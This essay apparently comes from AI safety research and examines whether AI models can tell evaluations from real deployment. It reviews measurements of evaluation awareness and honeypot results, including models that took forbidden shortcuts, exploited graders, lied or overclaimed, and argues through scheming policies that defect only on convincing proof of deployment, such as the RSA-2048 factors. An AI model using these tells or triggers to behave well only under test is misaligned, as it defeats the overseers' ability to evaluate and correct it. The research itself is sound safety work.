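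A model that follows this policy acts whenever it is sure it is deployed, so a single test that convinces it can also catch it. If one test in 100 is that convincing, 1,000 tests will include about ten. The tester therefore doesn't have to match every detail of deployment in every test, as the argument assumes. It is enough for some tests to include whatever the model would accept as proof. The model can respond by requiring stronger proof, but then the policy works only if deployment sometimes provides stronger proof than the tester can stage.

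### Real life is odd too

A discrepancy is a tell only if it is more common in tests than in deployment, and deployment also contains many mistakes and coincidences. When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to rate how realistic transcripts were, it sometimes labelled real coding sessions as tests with high confidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than Sonnet to rate real conversations as unrealistic when they were harmful or strange, so models may differ in which features they treat as signs of a test.

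One discrepancy is therefore not enough in general. But this objection matters less for a model that is waiting for proof of deployment. Suppose a model finds something odd in 99% of tests and 20% of real episodes. Finding an oddity raises the odds of a test only about fivefold, but finding none raises the odds of deployment 80-fold, because it happens in 80% of real episodes and 1% of tests. Oddities in real use prevent this model from being confident of deployment in only a fifth of real episodes. The tester would do better to produce more tests without oddities. If 10% of tests had none, finding none would raise the odds of deployment only eightfold.

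### Knowing which way a tell points

In the example with 200 details, the model had correct information about which ones were more common in tests. Before its release, a real model has to infer this without ever having been deployed. Suppose it gets 80 of the 200 backwards. In a typical test, those errors cancel most of the evidence from the other 120, and the odds it calculates that it is being tested fall from 55 to 1 to about 2 to 1. It will correctly classify situations as tests or real use only about 61% of the time.

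One small model seems to have made this kind of mistake. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the same realism win rate, with the tested model as its own judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the test as the real transcript in 66% of pairs, and in 83% after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Pure guessing would give 50%, so Haiku was detecting some difference between these tests and these real transcripts, but it had the labels backwards.

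The hacking exercises that accidentally reached real organisations' systems are a more serious example. The first three incidents that Anthropic found each involved a different model. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model can notice a tell and still draw the wrong conclusion, or draw the right conclusion and not act on it.

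Even so, a new model can draw on the great deal it has read by real people and organisations, and on much of the published research about tests. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* points out that models have learned patterns that testers don't know exist, for example in machine-learning papers. Developers may also train a model on large numbers of artificial situations, which could teach it to tell them from real ones. But a model that knows tests well and deployment poorly has difficulty telling whether an episode unlike any test it has seen is real or a new kind of test.

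### When details depend on each other

The figure of 55 to 1 also relies on the 200 details being independent. Suppose they come in 20 groups of ten, and the details in each group are always all present or all absent. The model then has only 20 pieces of evidence. In a typical test, 11 groups are present and 9 are absent, which shifts the odds by just 1.5 to 1. A model that overlooked the grouping would still calculate 55 to 1. If it still treated episodes as real whenever at most 40% of the details were present, it would mistake 13% of tests for real use and would soon be caught.

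In practice, details often have a common cause. If one program writes every email in a test, the emails may share dozens of peculiarities, but all of them together are not much more informative than a few. A tester may also be able to remove them all at once by replacing the program.

Dependence between details can also help the model. Suppose two details each appear in half of all tests and half of all real episodes. In real use they always occur together, while in tests they occur independently. Neither detail is informative alone, but an episode with only one of them must be a test. A tester who matched only the frequency of each detail would miss this.

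The count of 4,950 possible conflicts is too high for most scenes, because most pairs of facts are unrelated. If each of the 100 facts could conflict with only five others, there would be 250 pairs to check, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of facts. A tester can also copy connected facts from real records, where they already agree, but the copied material still has to fit whatever the tester adds. Kissane and colleagues found that real materials made their judge much less likely to flag a test as "too clean", but slightly more likely to flag inconsistent tool results. They suspect that the simulating model had trouble keeping track of the more complicated environments. Consistency therefore remains a serious problem in rich, closely connected scenes, even if the difficulty grows more slowly than the count of pairs suggests.

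### Retakes

The argument assumes that the tester builds a scene once and the model then inspects it. A reader of the cost essay objected that a tester could generate the scene as the model explores it, and rewind whenever the model notices a contradiction. The model doesn't remember the failed take after a rewind, so the tester needs only one take in which it notices nothing. If the model notices a flaw in 90% of takes, independently each time, the tester has a 99% chance of succeeding within 44 takes.

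Vojta accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would be easy in a complex situation. A capable model would keep finding flaws, and some would contradict events from much earlier, so the tester would have to discard a lot of work. Sometimes the model would become suspicious without the tester knowing why. Eventually the easiest way to keep one part of the scene consistent might be to build it properly, then the next part, until much of the environment actually existed.

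Kissane and colleagues tried a simple version. They told the simulating model to rewrite its last message whenever the tested model said it suspected a test. The final conversations contained fewer such remarks, but the researchers abandoned the approach. Its weakness is that a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the method keeps the conversations in which that happens. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of evaluations.

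Testers may also miss a difference that the model can detect. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes any observer, human or program, by which inputs it can tell apart, and proves that its judgements can't depend on differences it doesn't perceive. If a fake and a real record look identical to the testers, comparing more such pairs won't show them what gives the fake away. Adding another observer helps only if it can tell apart inputs that the existing ones confuse, but a group of observers can make more distinctions than any one member.

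A tool that reads a model's internal activity could be one such observer. *EvalDetectBench* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found signs of evaluation awareness inside Llama 3.3, a model whose internals are open to inspection. These tools have the same limit, because failing to separate two internal states doesn't show that the model treats them alike.

A copy of the tested model is an especially useful observer because it should be able to detect whatever the original can. Ahlqvist and colleagues used one as a critic. At each step of a test, the simulating model drafted four versions of its next move and revised each twice on the critic's advice. Copies of the tested model then picked the version that looked most like real use. The realism win rate rose for all four models tested.

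| Model under test | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Using more computing power for the revisions raised the rates further, so testers can make tests somewhat more realistic this way. But the critic also steered tests away from their intended subject. With GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scheming critic could also withhold the most useful tells. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this and expect that testers could discover such collusion in current and near-future models. Redwood Research similarly worries that a model that writes its own tests might plant tells in them. Testers might then have to rely on other models, which could be weaker.

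### Builders against detectors

More capable models do seem to find more discrepancies. In each of the three families of commercial models that *EvalDetectBench* covers, the newest model was the best at telling tests from real use. But stronger models also build better tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 built more realistic tests than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a stronger builder hardly helped the tester, while a stronger detector helped the model a great deal. When Sonnet 4.6 built tests for another copy of itself, without a critic, the tester's win rate was 10%. The rate was 12% when the stronger Opus 4.7 built the tests for Sonnet, but only 3% when Opus built them for a copy of itself. This is a single comparison between two models, with slightly different sets of scenarios, so it is weak evidence about the future.

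A more demanding experiment also favoured the detector. The researchers began each test with the first message of a real coding session and compared the result with that session, so the task could no longer reveal which was the test. No single method reached a win rate of 20% against Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

The detector may not stay ahead. Kovařík and colleagues liken the contest to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes while another learns to spot them. Under ideal conditions, that training ends with fakes the detector can't distinguish from real examples. But the method needs many real examples, and nobody has examples of a new model in real use before its release. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence that testing will eventually fail "far from conclusive".

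### Expense or impossibility

One discrepancy is not always enough to identify a test, because real life contains discrepancies too. The claim about weak tells holds if the model has learned whether each one indicates a test or real use, and if enough of them are independent. Rich scenes, at least, do need to be consistent, and making them so takes a lot of work. More capable models probably do find more tells, but that doesn't show how fast test-building will improve.

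Together, the surviving premises make a good case that realistic tests of high-stakes situations will take a lot of time, data and computing power, perhaps more than anyone will accept. They don't establish that such tests are impossible, because a tester with enough of these resources could fix every flaw they describe. An argument for impossibility would need a fact that testers couldn't fake, whatever their resources.

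Redwood Research thinks that someone could produce inputs realistic enough to convince a scheming model, but that this might take enormous effort and it might still be hard to know that no tells remained. If a scheming model has a one in ten chance of seeing through the tests and passing them all, a clean record can shift the odds against scheming by at most a factor of 10, however many tests there are. Redwood Research estimates that a developer who wants to stop 95% of scheming models, while wrongly stopping only 10% of the others, needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of about 20.

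## How well models tell tests from real use now

Researchers have several ways to measure how often current models recognise that they are being tested. They can count how often a model mentions a possible test in what it writes while it works. They can also stop the model and ask whether it is being tested, or tell it about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods give different results, sometimes for the same model.

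### Suspicion in the newest models

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

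The model might suspect a test just as often in real work, so the 96% doesn't measure how well it tells the two apart. Models also don't always act on their suspicion. Souly and colleagues observed that models often mention a possible test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 on how models behave when told they are being tested. It used a honeypot, a test that gives the model an apparently real opportunity to misbehave, in this case by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

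peralice calls the result very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and measurement is expensive, so peralice tried only the line that had looked most telling in earlier experiments. The post's original title called the model "very, very paranoid", and peralice withdrew that description after a reader's comment. The experiment also measures what Fable does when someone tells it about a test, which is different from noticing one.

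Other results in the same post are more suggestive of a model noticing that it is being tested. On peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable did exploit an unintended scoring flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice's impression is that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. A model that recognised honeypots and behaved well only in them would produce this pattern, though a single ordinary task is weak evidence for it.

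### Six models in a test and in real use

Interpreting the 96% figure requires a matching figure from deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, collected both kinds of figure for six models. They tested whether an agent respects a warning that it meets during a long task, and found similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

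These rates set a minimum for how different the two settings were. Across the six models, the lowest rate in tests was 33.5 percentage points above the highest rate in real use. By the data processing inequality, a model's remarks can't differ more between the settings than its observations do, so the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.335 for every model, apart from sampling error. A perfect guesser who saw tests and real cases equally often would be right at least 67% of the time. Some of the difference between the settings may come from the tasks, because Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

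Awareness of a test does not always lead to better behaviour. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

The explanation seems to lie in what the models thought the test was for. The success rate was 46.1% over all attempts, and 61.3% when a model's reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings. It was only 22.8% when a model mistook the test for one of resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. Those models may well have taken the warning for a planted instruction that they were supposed to ignore.

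These percentages alone don't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour, since a confusing version of the task, for instance, could have produced both a wrong guess and a wrong action. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

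That result doesn't necessarily conflict with Fable's response to one added line. The line announced a test, but it also said that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. Fable may have reacted to that part, and peralice's experiment can't show which part mattered. Fable is also a different model and faced a different temptation.

Guessing what a grader wants can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether it guesses correctly. A developer couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every test score, because the gap was more than three times as large for one model as for another. The scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, although six models is a small sample for establishing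 a ranking.

None of this is reassuring about scheming models. A schemer that understood the purpose of a safety test would be counted among the models that guessed correctly, and it would appear safe.

### Asking models to sort transcripts

Counting remarks captures only what a model happens to write. *EvalDetectBench*, from September 2026, instead has a model read a transcript and answer up to five closed questions about it, such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen from a real need. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that reveal one model's ability to recognize tests may not reveal another's.

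The study used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and summarised each model's performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a model that ranks every test above every real transcript gets 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. OpenAI's models improved from 0.78 (GPT-4.1) to 0.83 (GPT-5.4), and Google's from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), each within a year. All 12 came out before April 2026, and much stronger models have come out since.

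An AUC also implies a minimum TV. Wherever one draws the line between suspicious and unsuspicious scores, the share of tests above it can exceed the share of real transcripts above it by no more than TV. It follows that

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

For Opus 4.6, the right-hand side is 1 − √0.22, or about 0.53, so the best possible guesser would be right at least 76% of the time on these transcripts.

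Some of that distance comes from the choice of transcripts rather than from clumsy staging. Chats make up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real transcripts, and the rest record agents at work. A model could reach an AUC of 0.60 just by labeling every chat a test and every agent transcript real use. The researchers also took their real transcripts from public sources, which probably don't match any one company's traffic.

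The models also differ in what they treat as evidence. One task was to make a spreadsheet of a firm's profits, and the instructions included a notice that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the notice as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task practical, reasoning that real workflows also include review criteria.

### Transcripts that betray their author

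*EvalDetectBench* also revealed an error that could affect many such measurements. The researchers took real transcripts from six models and had each model judge all of them. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, although all the transcripts were real. On the scale from 0 to 1, Opus's transcripts scored 0.155 lower than the rest. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have accounted for none.

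Either the models' style or their users' tasks could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers kept only the user's first message from each conversation and had the judge write its own reply. The ranking reversed, and the tasks from Opus 4.5's users now looked the most like tests. Its replies had evidently made those conversations look real.

The cleanest remedy is to show each judge only real transcripts from its own model family, but there may not be enough of them. The researchers therefore group real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agent work. They rescale the scores in each group so that their average and spread match those of the judge's own family, then move each original score a tenth of the way towards the rescaled one. They keep the step small because some groups contain few transcripts.

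The researchers applied this correction to six commercial models. It raised their AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the result with own-family transcripts. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected, so it probably understates what those models can do. The researchers call the correction pragmatic and don't know how much error remains after it.

### What greater realism achieved

In a case study published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues made a more closely controlled comparison. They took records of real work that their institute had done with the coding assistant Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. They then showed three models pairs of transcripts, one real and one staged, and asked which was the test. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance.

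The same error may have affected these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judge produced its own staged ones. For every judge except Sonnet, the two transcripts therefore came from different models, and a preference for one model's style could have biased the answers in either direction.

Souly and colleagues also measured how much more realistic their environment was than Petri, the open tool they built it on. They ran the sabotage scenarios in both versions and asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare them. It judged the original more test-like 74% of the time. The tested models also mentioned testing less often in the new version. But when the researchers showed them one transcript at a time, the models still classified a large share of the improved sabotage scenarios as tests, only slightly smaller than with the original.

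Developers have since made their tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI warns that such gains may not last, because the next generation of models may easily identify a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one. It has the same concern about tests built from production records, where a simulated tool's inconsistent replies can reveal that the model is being tested.

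### The measurements of 2025

*EvalDetectBench* borrowed its method from Joe Needham and colleagues, who made the first systematic measurement in 2025. In their study, as described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The transcripts were split evenly between tests and real use, and between chats and agent work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent work. On chats, even the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77. All of them guessed "test" too often.

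The models were fairly good at identifying a test's purpose when they could choose from a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right purpose 84% of the time without a hint that the transcript came from a test. On open questions, which offered no list, it was right nearly half the time. An agent at work gets no list either, which may help explain why the models in OpenAI's study so often guessed wrong.

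Also in 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of openly available models. *EvalDetectBench* reports that they found this awareness increased predictably with scale in four model families. Together with the improvement within commercial families, this suggests that models get better at recognizing tests as their general ability grows, rather than because of one company's training.

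Only comparisons within one study can show progress. The scores of 0.83 in 2025 and 0.89 in 2026 come from different transcripts, so they don't show a trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.76. The model hadn't changed, so the drop must come from the transcripts and the method.

### What models leave unsaid

The same caution applies to counts of what models write. Published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness in about 13% of cases, by calling out the testers or refusing to answer. Souly and colleagues found that it mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 36.3% with one. *EvalDetectBench* cites a figure from Anthropic that rose from 20% to 80% during training. Each rate depends on the scenarios used and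 on how awareness was defined.

A model that rarely mentions testing may also be good at recognizing tests. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but when asked to tell sabotage tests from real work, it did as well or slightly better. GPT-5's rate of mentioning testing was zero, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't recognize the tests.

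A model's internal activity offers some evidence of awareness that it doesn't put into words. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Transformer reports that these representations became active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good behavior.

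Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, which is a fairly innocent mechanism. It would still distort the measurement if real use doesn't provide the same reminder. A representation of suspicious content might also respond to an ordinary fraud, so its activity doesn't prove that the model has recognised a test. According to Business Standard, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

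Asking a model directly can reveal that it recognizes a test even when it wouldn't say so unprompted, but only if it answers honestly. *EvalDetectBench* treats the result as an upper limit on how well the model recognizes tests unprompted, on the grounds that a model that can't recognize them when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. A scheming model would have a reason to misclassify the transcripts on purpose, and neither this benchmark nor earlier work has tested for that.

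### Measuring a model that nobody has used yet

Knowing whether a new model can tell tests from real use matters most to its developer before release. But measuring this requires examples of both, and an unreleased model has no record of real use.

One substitute for a new model's own real conversations is to show it those of older models. It may then react to the older models' style, the error *EvalDetectBench* found. Another is to cut off the end of a real conversation and let the new model continue it. *EvalDetectBench* tested this by replacing the last one to nine messages. The identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variance in scores, and replacing more messages brought no steady improvement.

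*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models voiced suspicion of being tested at roughly the same rate in simulated use as in real use, but this doesn't solve the problem either. The real rate can only be measured on a model already in use, so the developer of a new model must assume that the match will carry over.

Companies also use new models internally before release. This is real use, because the models' actions take effect. OpenAI monitors this use but cautions that it reflects the habits of its own researchers and may not generalise. A model that can't tell tests from real work at an AI company might still do so at a hospital or a bank.

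### A limit set by human red teams

A developer could instead try to estimate an upper limit on the model's ability without relying on its cooperation or honesty. A human red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would get the same material as the model and try to tell tests from real use. If skilled people with plenty of time failed, and the model were no better at the task than they were, the model would fail too.

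The 2025 study gives an idea of how this would work, because two human reviewers sorted transcripts alongside the models. The reviewers reached an AUC of 0.81 on chats, a little above the best model, and 0.996 on agent work, against 0.95 for the best model. Since they did better in both cases, their scores were valid upper limits for those nine models. But the limit of 0.996 gave no reassurance, because it allowed for almost perfect recognition. A red team's result is reassuring only when the team fails to tell tests from real use.

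The assumption that people are at least as good as the model is also getting harder to defend. Models have improved since 2025, and they may respond to regularities that people overlook, such as the style that made Opus 4.5's transcripts look real to all six judges. AI assistants could help the team narrow this gap if the developer trusted them to report everything they noticed.

Even a red team as good as the model could easily measure the wrong thing. An AUC is an average, but a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is deployed needs just a few recognisable episodes. The team should therefore look for real episodes that it can identify with certainty. If it examines 300 and finds none, the true share is probably below 1%. But even a share of 0.5% would give a model 5,000 opportunities to misbehave in a million episodes. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the team would have to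 examine about 300,000 real episodes and find none.

### From existing tests to possible ones

High recognition rates prove that particular tests differ from particular samples of real use, but they do not establish a limit on how closely a better test could resemble real use. Recognition rates rise steadily from one model to the next in *EvalDetectBench*, but this shows only that newer models are better at recognising existing tests.

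The low rates have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues' results on ordinary coding tasks suggest that staged work can sometimes pass for real use in practice. But 62% is above chance, and a stronger model, or the same model asked better questions, might have detected more differences. No finite experiment could establish perfect indistinguishability, because a difference that appears once in a million episodes would almost certainly be absent from a sample of a few hundred.

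The sabotage scenarios in that study stood out even though they ran in the same environment as the coding tasks. When classifying them, the models often cited the high stakes and the sensitive situation, which a more realistic environment would not remove. This may be a sign of the *safe-to-dangerous shift*, the difference that remains between tests and deployment because a test must limit the harm a model can do, and a deployment can't do the same and still be useful.

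## Consequences that a test cannot stage

The safe-to-dangerous shift would remain even if a tester had unlimited money and reproduced every detail of the setting, because the real access to people, money or machines that makes a deployed model useful also gives it some power to cause harm.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post from 2026, explains why this difference also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. A new model has no record of real use, and nobody can safely deploy it to create one until they know it isn't scheming. A developer might instead compare the model's behaviour in a mock deployment with its behaviour in a mock test. But the mock deployment also has to be safe, so it is another test, and the model would be right to treat both as tests.

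The post therefore proposes sending a human red team into a setting that really is dangerous, with working access to the internet and a computing cluster. It adds that this is unlikely to work for models far above human ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a broader argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. He argued that developers can't train a model by letting it do lethal things and correcting it when people die, so they have to train it in safe conditions and its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only in dangerous conditions, because a model has no real option of overpowering its creators until it is able to. Developers can stage a simplified version of that option earlier, but Yudkowsky expects that training against it would produce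 only patches, which would fail in the real case and might leave nobody alive to try again.

Yudkowsky worries about whether good behaviour carries over from tests to real use, a concern that would remain even if the model never suspected a test. The 2026 argument is about whether the model can recognise the change. Yudkowsky also denies claiming that any of the problems on the list is impossible in principle. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, people might solve them all.

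The argument that models can recognise tests because tests must be safe needs more support than it usually gets. Safety is a fact about the situation, and the model has access only to its observations, so the shift from safe tests to dangerous real use gives a test away only if it changes something the model can observe. For example, a switch wired to a real pump and a switch wired to nothing can look the same until someone presses them.

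### Inputs that no tester can produce

There are some observations that no tester can produce. The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and concerns adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. Evan Hubinger describes the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

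RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public mathematical challenge, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Business Standard's *Could AI break RSA-2048, an encryption protecting modern banking* explains that conventional computers have no known practical way to recover the primes from their product. A model could behave well unless its input contains those two primes, checking any candidates with a single multiplication. A tester who understood this rule perfectly still couldn't trigger the bad behavior without finding the primes. But if someone publishes them, they may appear in the model's input during deployment.

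This observation has zero probability in tests and a small positive probability in deployment. Testing therefore lacks full support, and making the test setting more realistic cannot fix that. The total variation distance (TV) may still be tiny, since hardly any real conversation would contain the primes.

Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Other things a tester lacks are easier to fake. A tester can't know next year's news but can make some up, and a model that has only the text in front of it can't confirm a reported election result, though it can confirm the primes without trusting anyone. The strict form of the argument covers only observations that a model can check in this way, which excludes most of what it sees in real use.

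路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, reviewed public statements up to 5 December and found no government, company or research team claiming to have broken RSA-2048. Rumours had spread in late November that an AI company had done so, but the security firm RSA Security called them unfounded.

Smaller numbers from the same challenge have been factored recently. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days of computing on a single graphics chip, or roughly $414,000. Later that month an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, factored the slightly longer RSA-896 with help from Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Lu used a known method whose computing time rises steeply with the length of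 the number, so the RSA-260 result doesn't make RSA-2048 feasible to factor. A large quantum computer could factor it, but none big enough exists yet. 路老闆 notes that the estimated size of the machine fell from 20 million quantum bits in 2019 to under one million in 2025.

If the primes became public, testers could put them in tests like any other text. If a tester obtained them secretly, a test containing them would be extremely convincing. A model that treats the primes as proof of deployment is therefore assuming that its testers can't get them, and AI companies are now better placed than most to make that assumption false. The model could instead choose a longer number or another kind of puzzle. Testers may overcome any one of these barriers, but they have no general method for overcoming all of them.

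Christiano suggests, in a reply that Hubinger develops, that the tester describe the input instead of producing it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to occur in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that input. This might work, but it isn't a test of the model's behaviour. Nobody can run the model on the input, so the second estimate has to come from examining the model's internal workings, and Hubinger acknowledges that this depends on tools that a deceptive model can't fool.

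Hubinger also considers conditions that may be impossible. If an inspector found that a model would misbehave on seeing a certain kind of number, but mathematicians didn't know whether any such number existed, the inspector couldn't tell whether the rule was dangerous or would never take effect.

The RSA-2048 example is artificial. It shows that no set of tests can cover everything that might reach a model that reads arbitrary text, but it doesn't show that proof of real use will arrive together with an opportunity the model would take.

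### Responses too large to imitate

A different argument concerns how the world reacts. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to a proposal they have heard from AI researchers. The proposal is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times, so that when it reaches the real world it will suspect another simulation and behave.

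They reply that the AI would notice how large and detailed reality is. The real world contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. It also contains a plausible account of the AI's origin, in which simple physical laws led to the evolution of primates, who built computers. A computer game contains nothing that could have produced the AI playing it.

This is a good objection to the nested simulations, but it has little bearing on most tests of language models. A tester who stages a fake bank does so inside the real world. The model has read about physics, evolution and AI companies, and all of that is as true during the test as in deployment. Knowing where it came from doesn't tell the model whether the bank exists. (Whether it might doubt the reality of the whole universe is a separate matter.)

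Their other example applies to staged episodes as well. Suppose a superhuman AI makes a trade on the stock market, and over the next 24 hours people and firms respond with a billion trades. Yudkowsky and Soares think the operators could easily generate a billion stupid trades but would find it implausibly hard to imitate that many intelligent reactions.

How hard it is to imitate a market's response depends partly on price. For a billion trades in a day, or more than 11,000 a second, imitating the thinking behind each trade would cost $10 million at one cent per trade and $1 billion at a dollar. AI that reasons as well as a human trader may become cheap enough to lower the total. A tester could therefore in principle buy the market's response, unlike the RSA primes, so this part of the argument belongs with the earlier one about cost as a signal.

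The tester also only has to imitate what the model can notice. One simple method is to replay genuine market records and leave out the effect of the model's own order. Suppose the order would move the price by 0.01% in a live market, while the price normally varies by about 1% over the same period. The model would need to place about 40,000 such orders before it could tell a replay from a live market 84% of the time. If its order would move the price by 3%, it could tell them apart 93% of the time after a single order. A replay can therefore work for a model whose effect on the price is small compared with normal variation, but it fails for one powerful enough to move the market, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

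### Evidence of having been deployed for a while

Deployment also changes the world gradually. When millions of people use a model, some write about it, build on its work and complain about its mistakes. None of this has happened in the first hour, so there may be no difference between the last test and the first real episode. After a year, perhaps one real episode in 20 contains some trace of the model's earlier work. Tests before release can't contain genuine traces, because none exist yet.

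A tester can forge some of these consequences. The model can write the documents it supposedly produced last spring, and another model can write the reactions to them. These forgeries are harder to get right than an ordinary fake office because they have to fit an invented history, but the model can't prove by calculation that they are fake.

Even a genuine trace of real use shows only that testing before release is over. The developer can keep testing the model after release, and by then has a year of real records containing the same kinds of traces. Later tests may therefore include traces that once distinguished real use from testing.

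A reader of *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* asked how a model could know that it wasn't in a test from the future. Testers in 2032 might have much better tools and tell the model that it was still 2026. Vojta agreed that developers should run such tests but doubted that they would deter a model from seizing power. Suppose a model sees what looks like a chance to seize power in 2028, and the chance is too elaborate for anyone to have faked at that time. It could be real or a test staged in 2032. If the model's policy is to act on such chances, it will already have acted on the real one in 2028, and if it succeeded, nobody will stage the later test.

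This reply depends on the real opportunity coming first and the attempt succeeding. It is much weaker for harms that leave the developer in charge, because later tests could still expose the model and lead the developer to retrain it.

### Before the first action and after it

Market reactions and traces of past work all follow something the model has done. They can't tell it anything before it first acts.

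Engineers might consult a model once, during a storm, about whether to open a dam's floodgates. The model can base its decision only on what it receives beforehand, such as the request, the weather reports and the water levels. A tester has to match only those observations and can end the episode as soon as the model answers. No water will move in the test, but that evidence would come too late to affect the model's decision. If the observations before the decision are equally likely in a test and in deployment, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the safe-to-dangerous shift gives the model no information. The model could check whether the gates are real by opening them, but in a test this would also show the tester that it would open them.

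The argument from real consequences therefore fails for a single irreversible choice. The tester still has to make the request and the readings convincing, and these may already include traces of a long deployment. But those are difficulties in faking the setting or the history, and the flood itself doesn't add to them.

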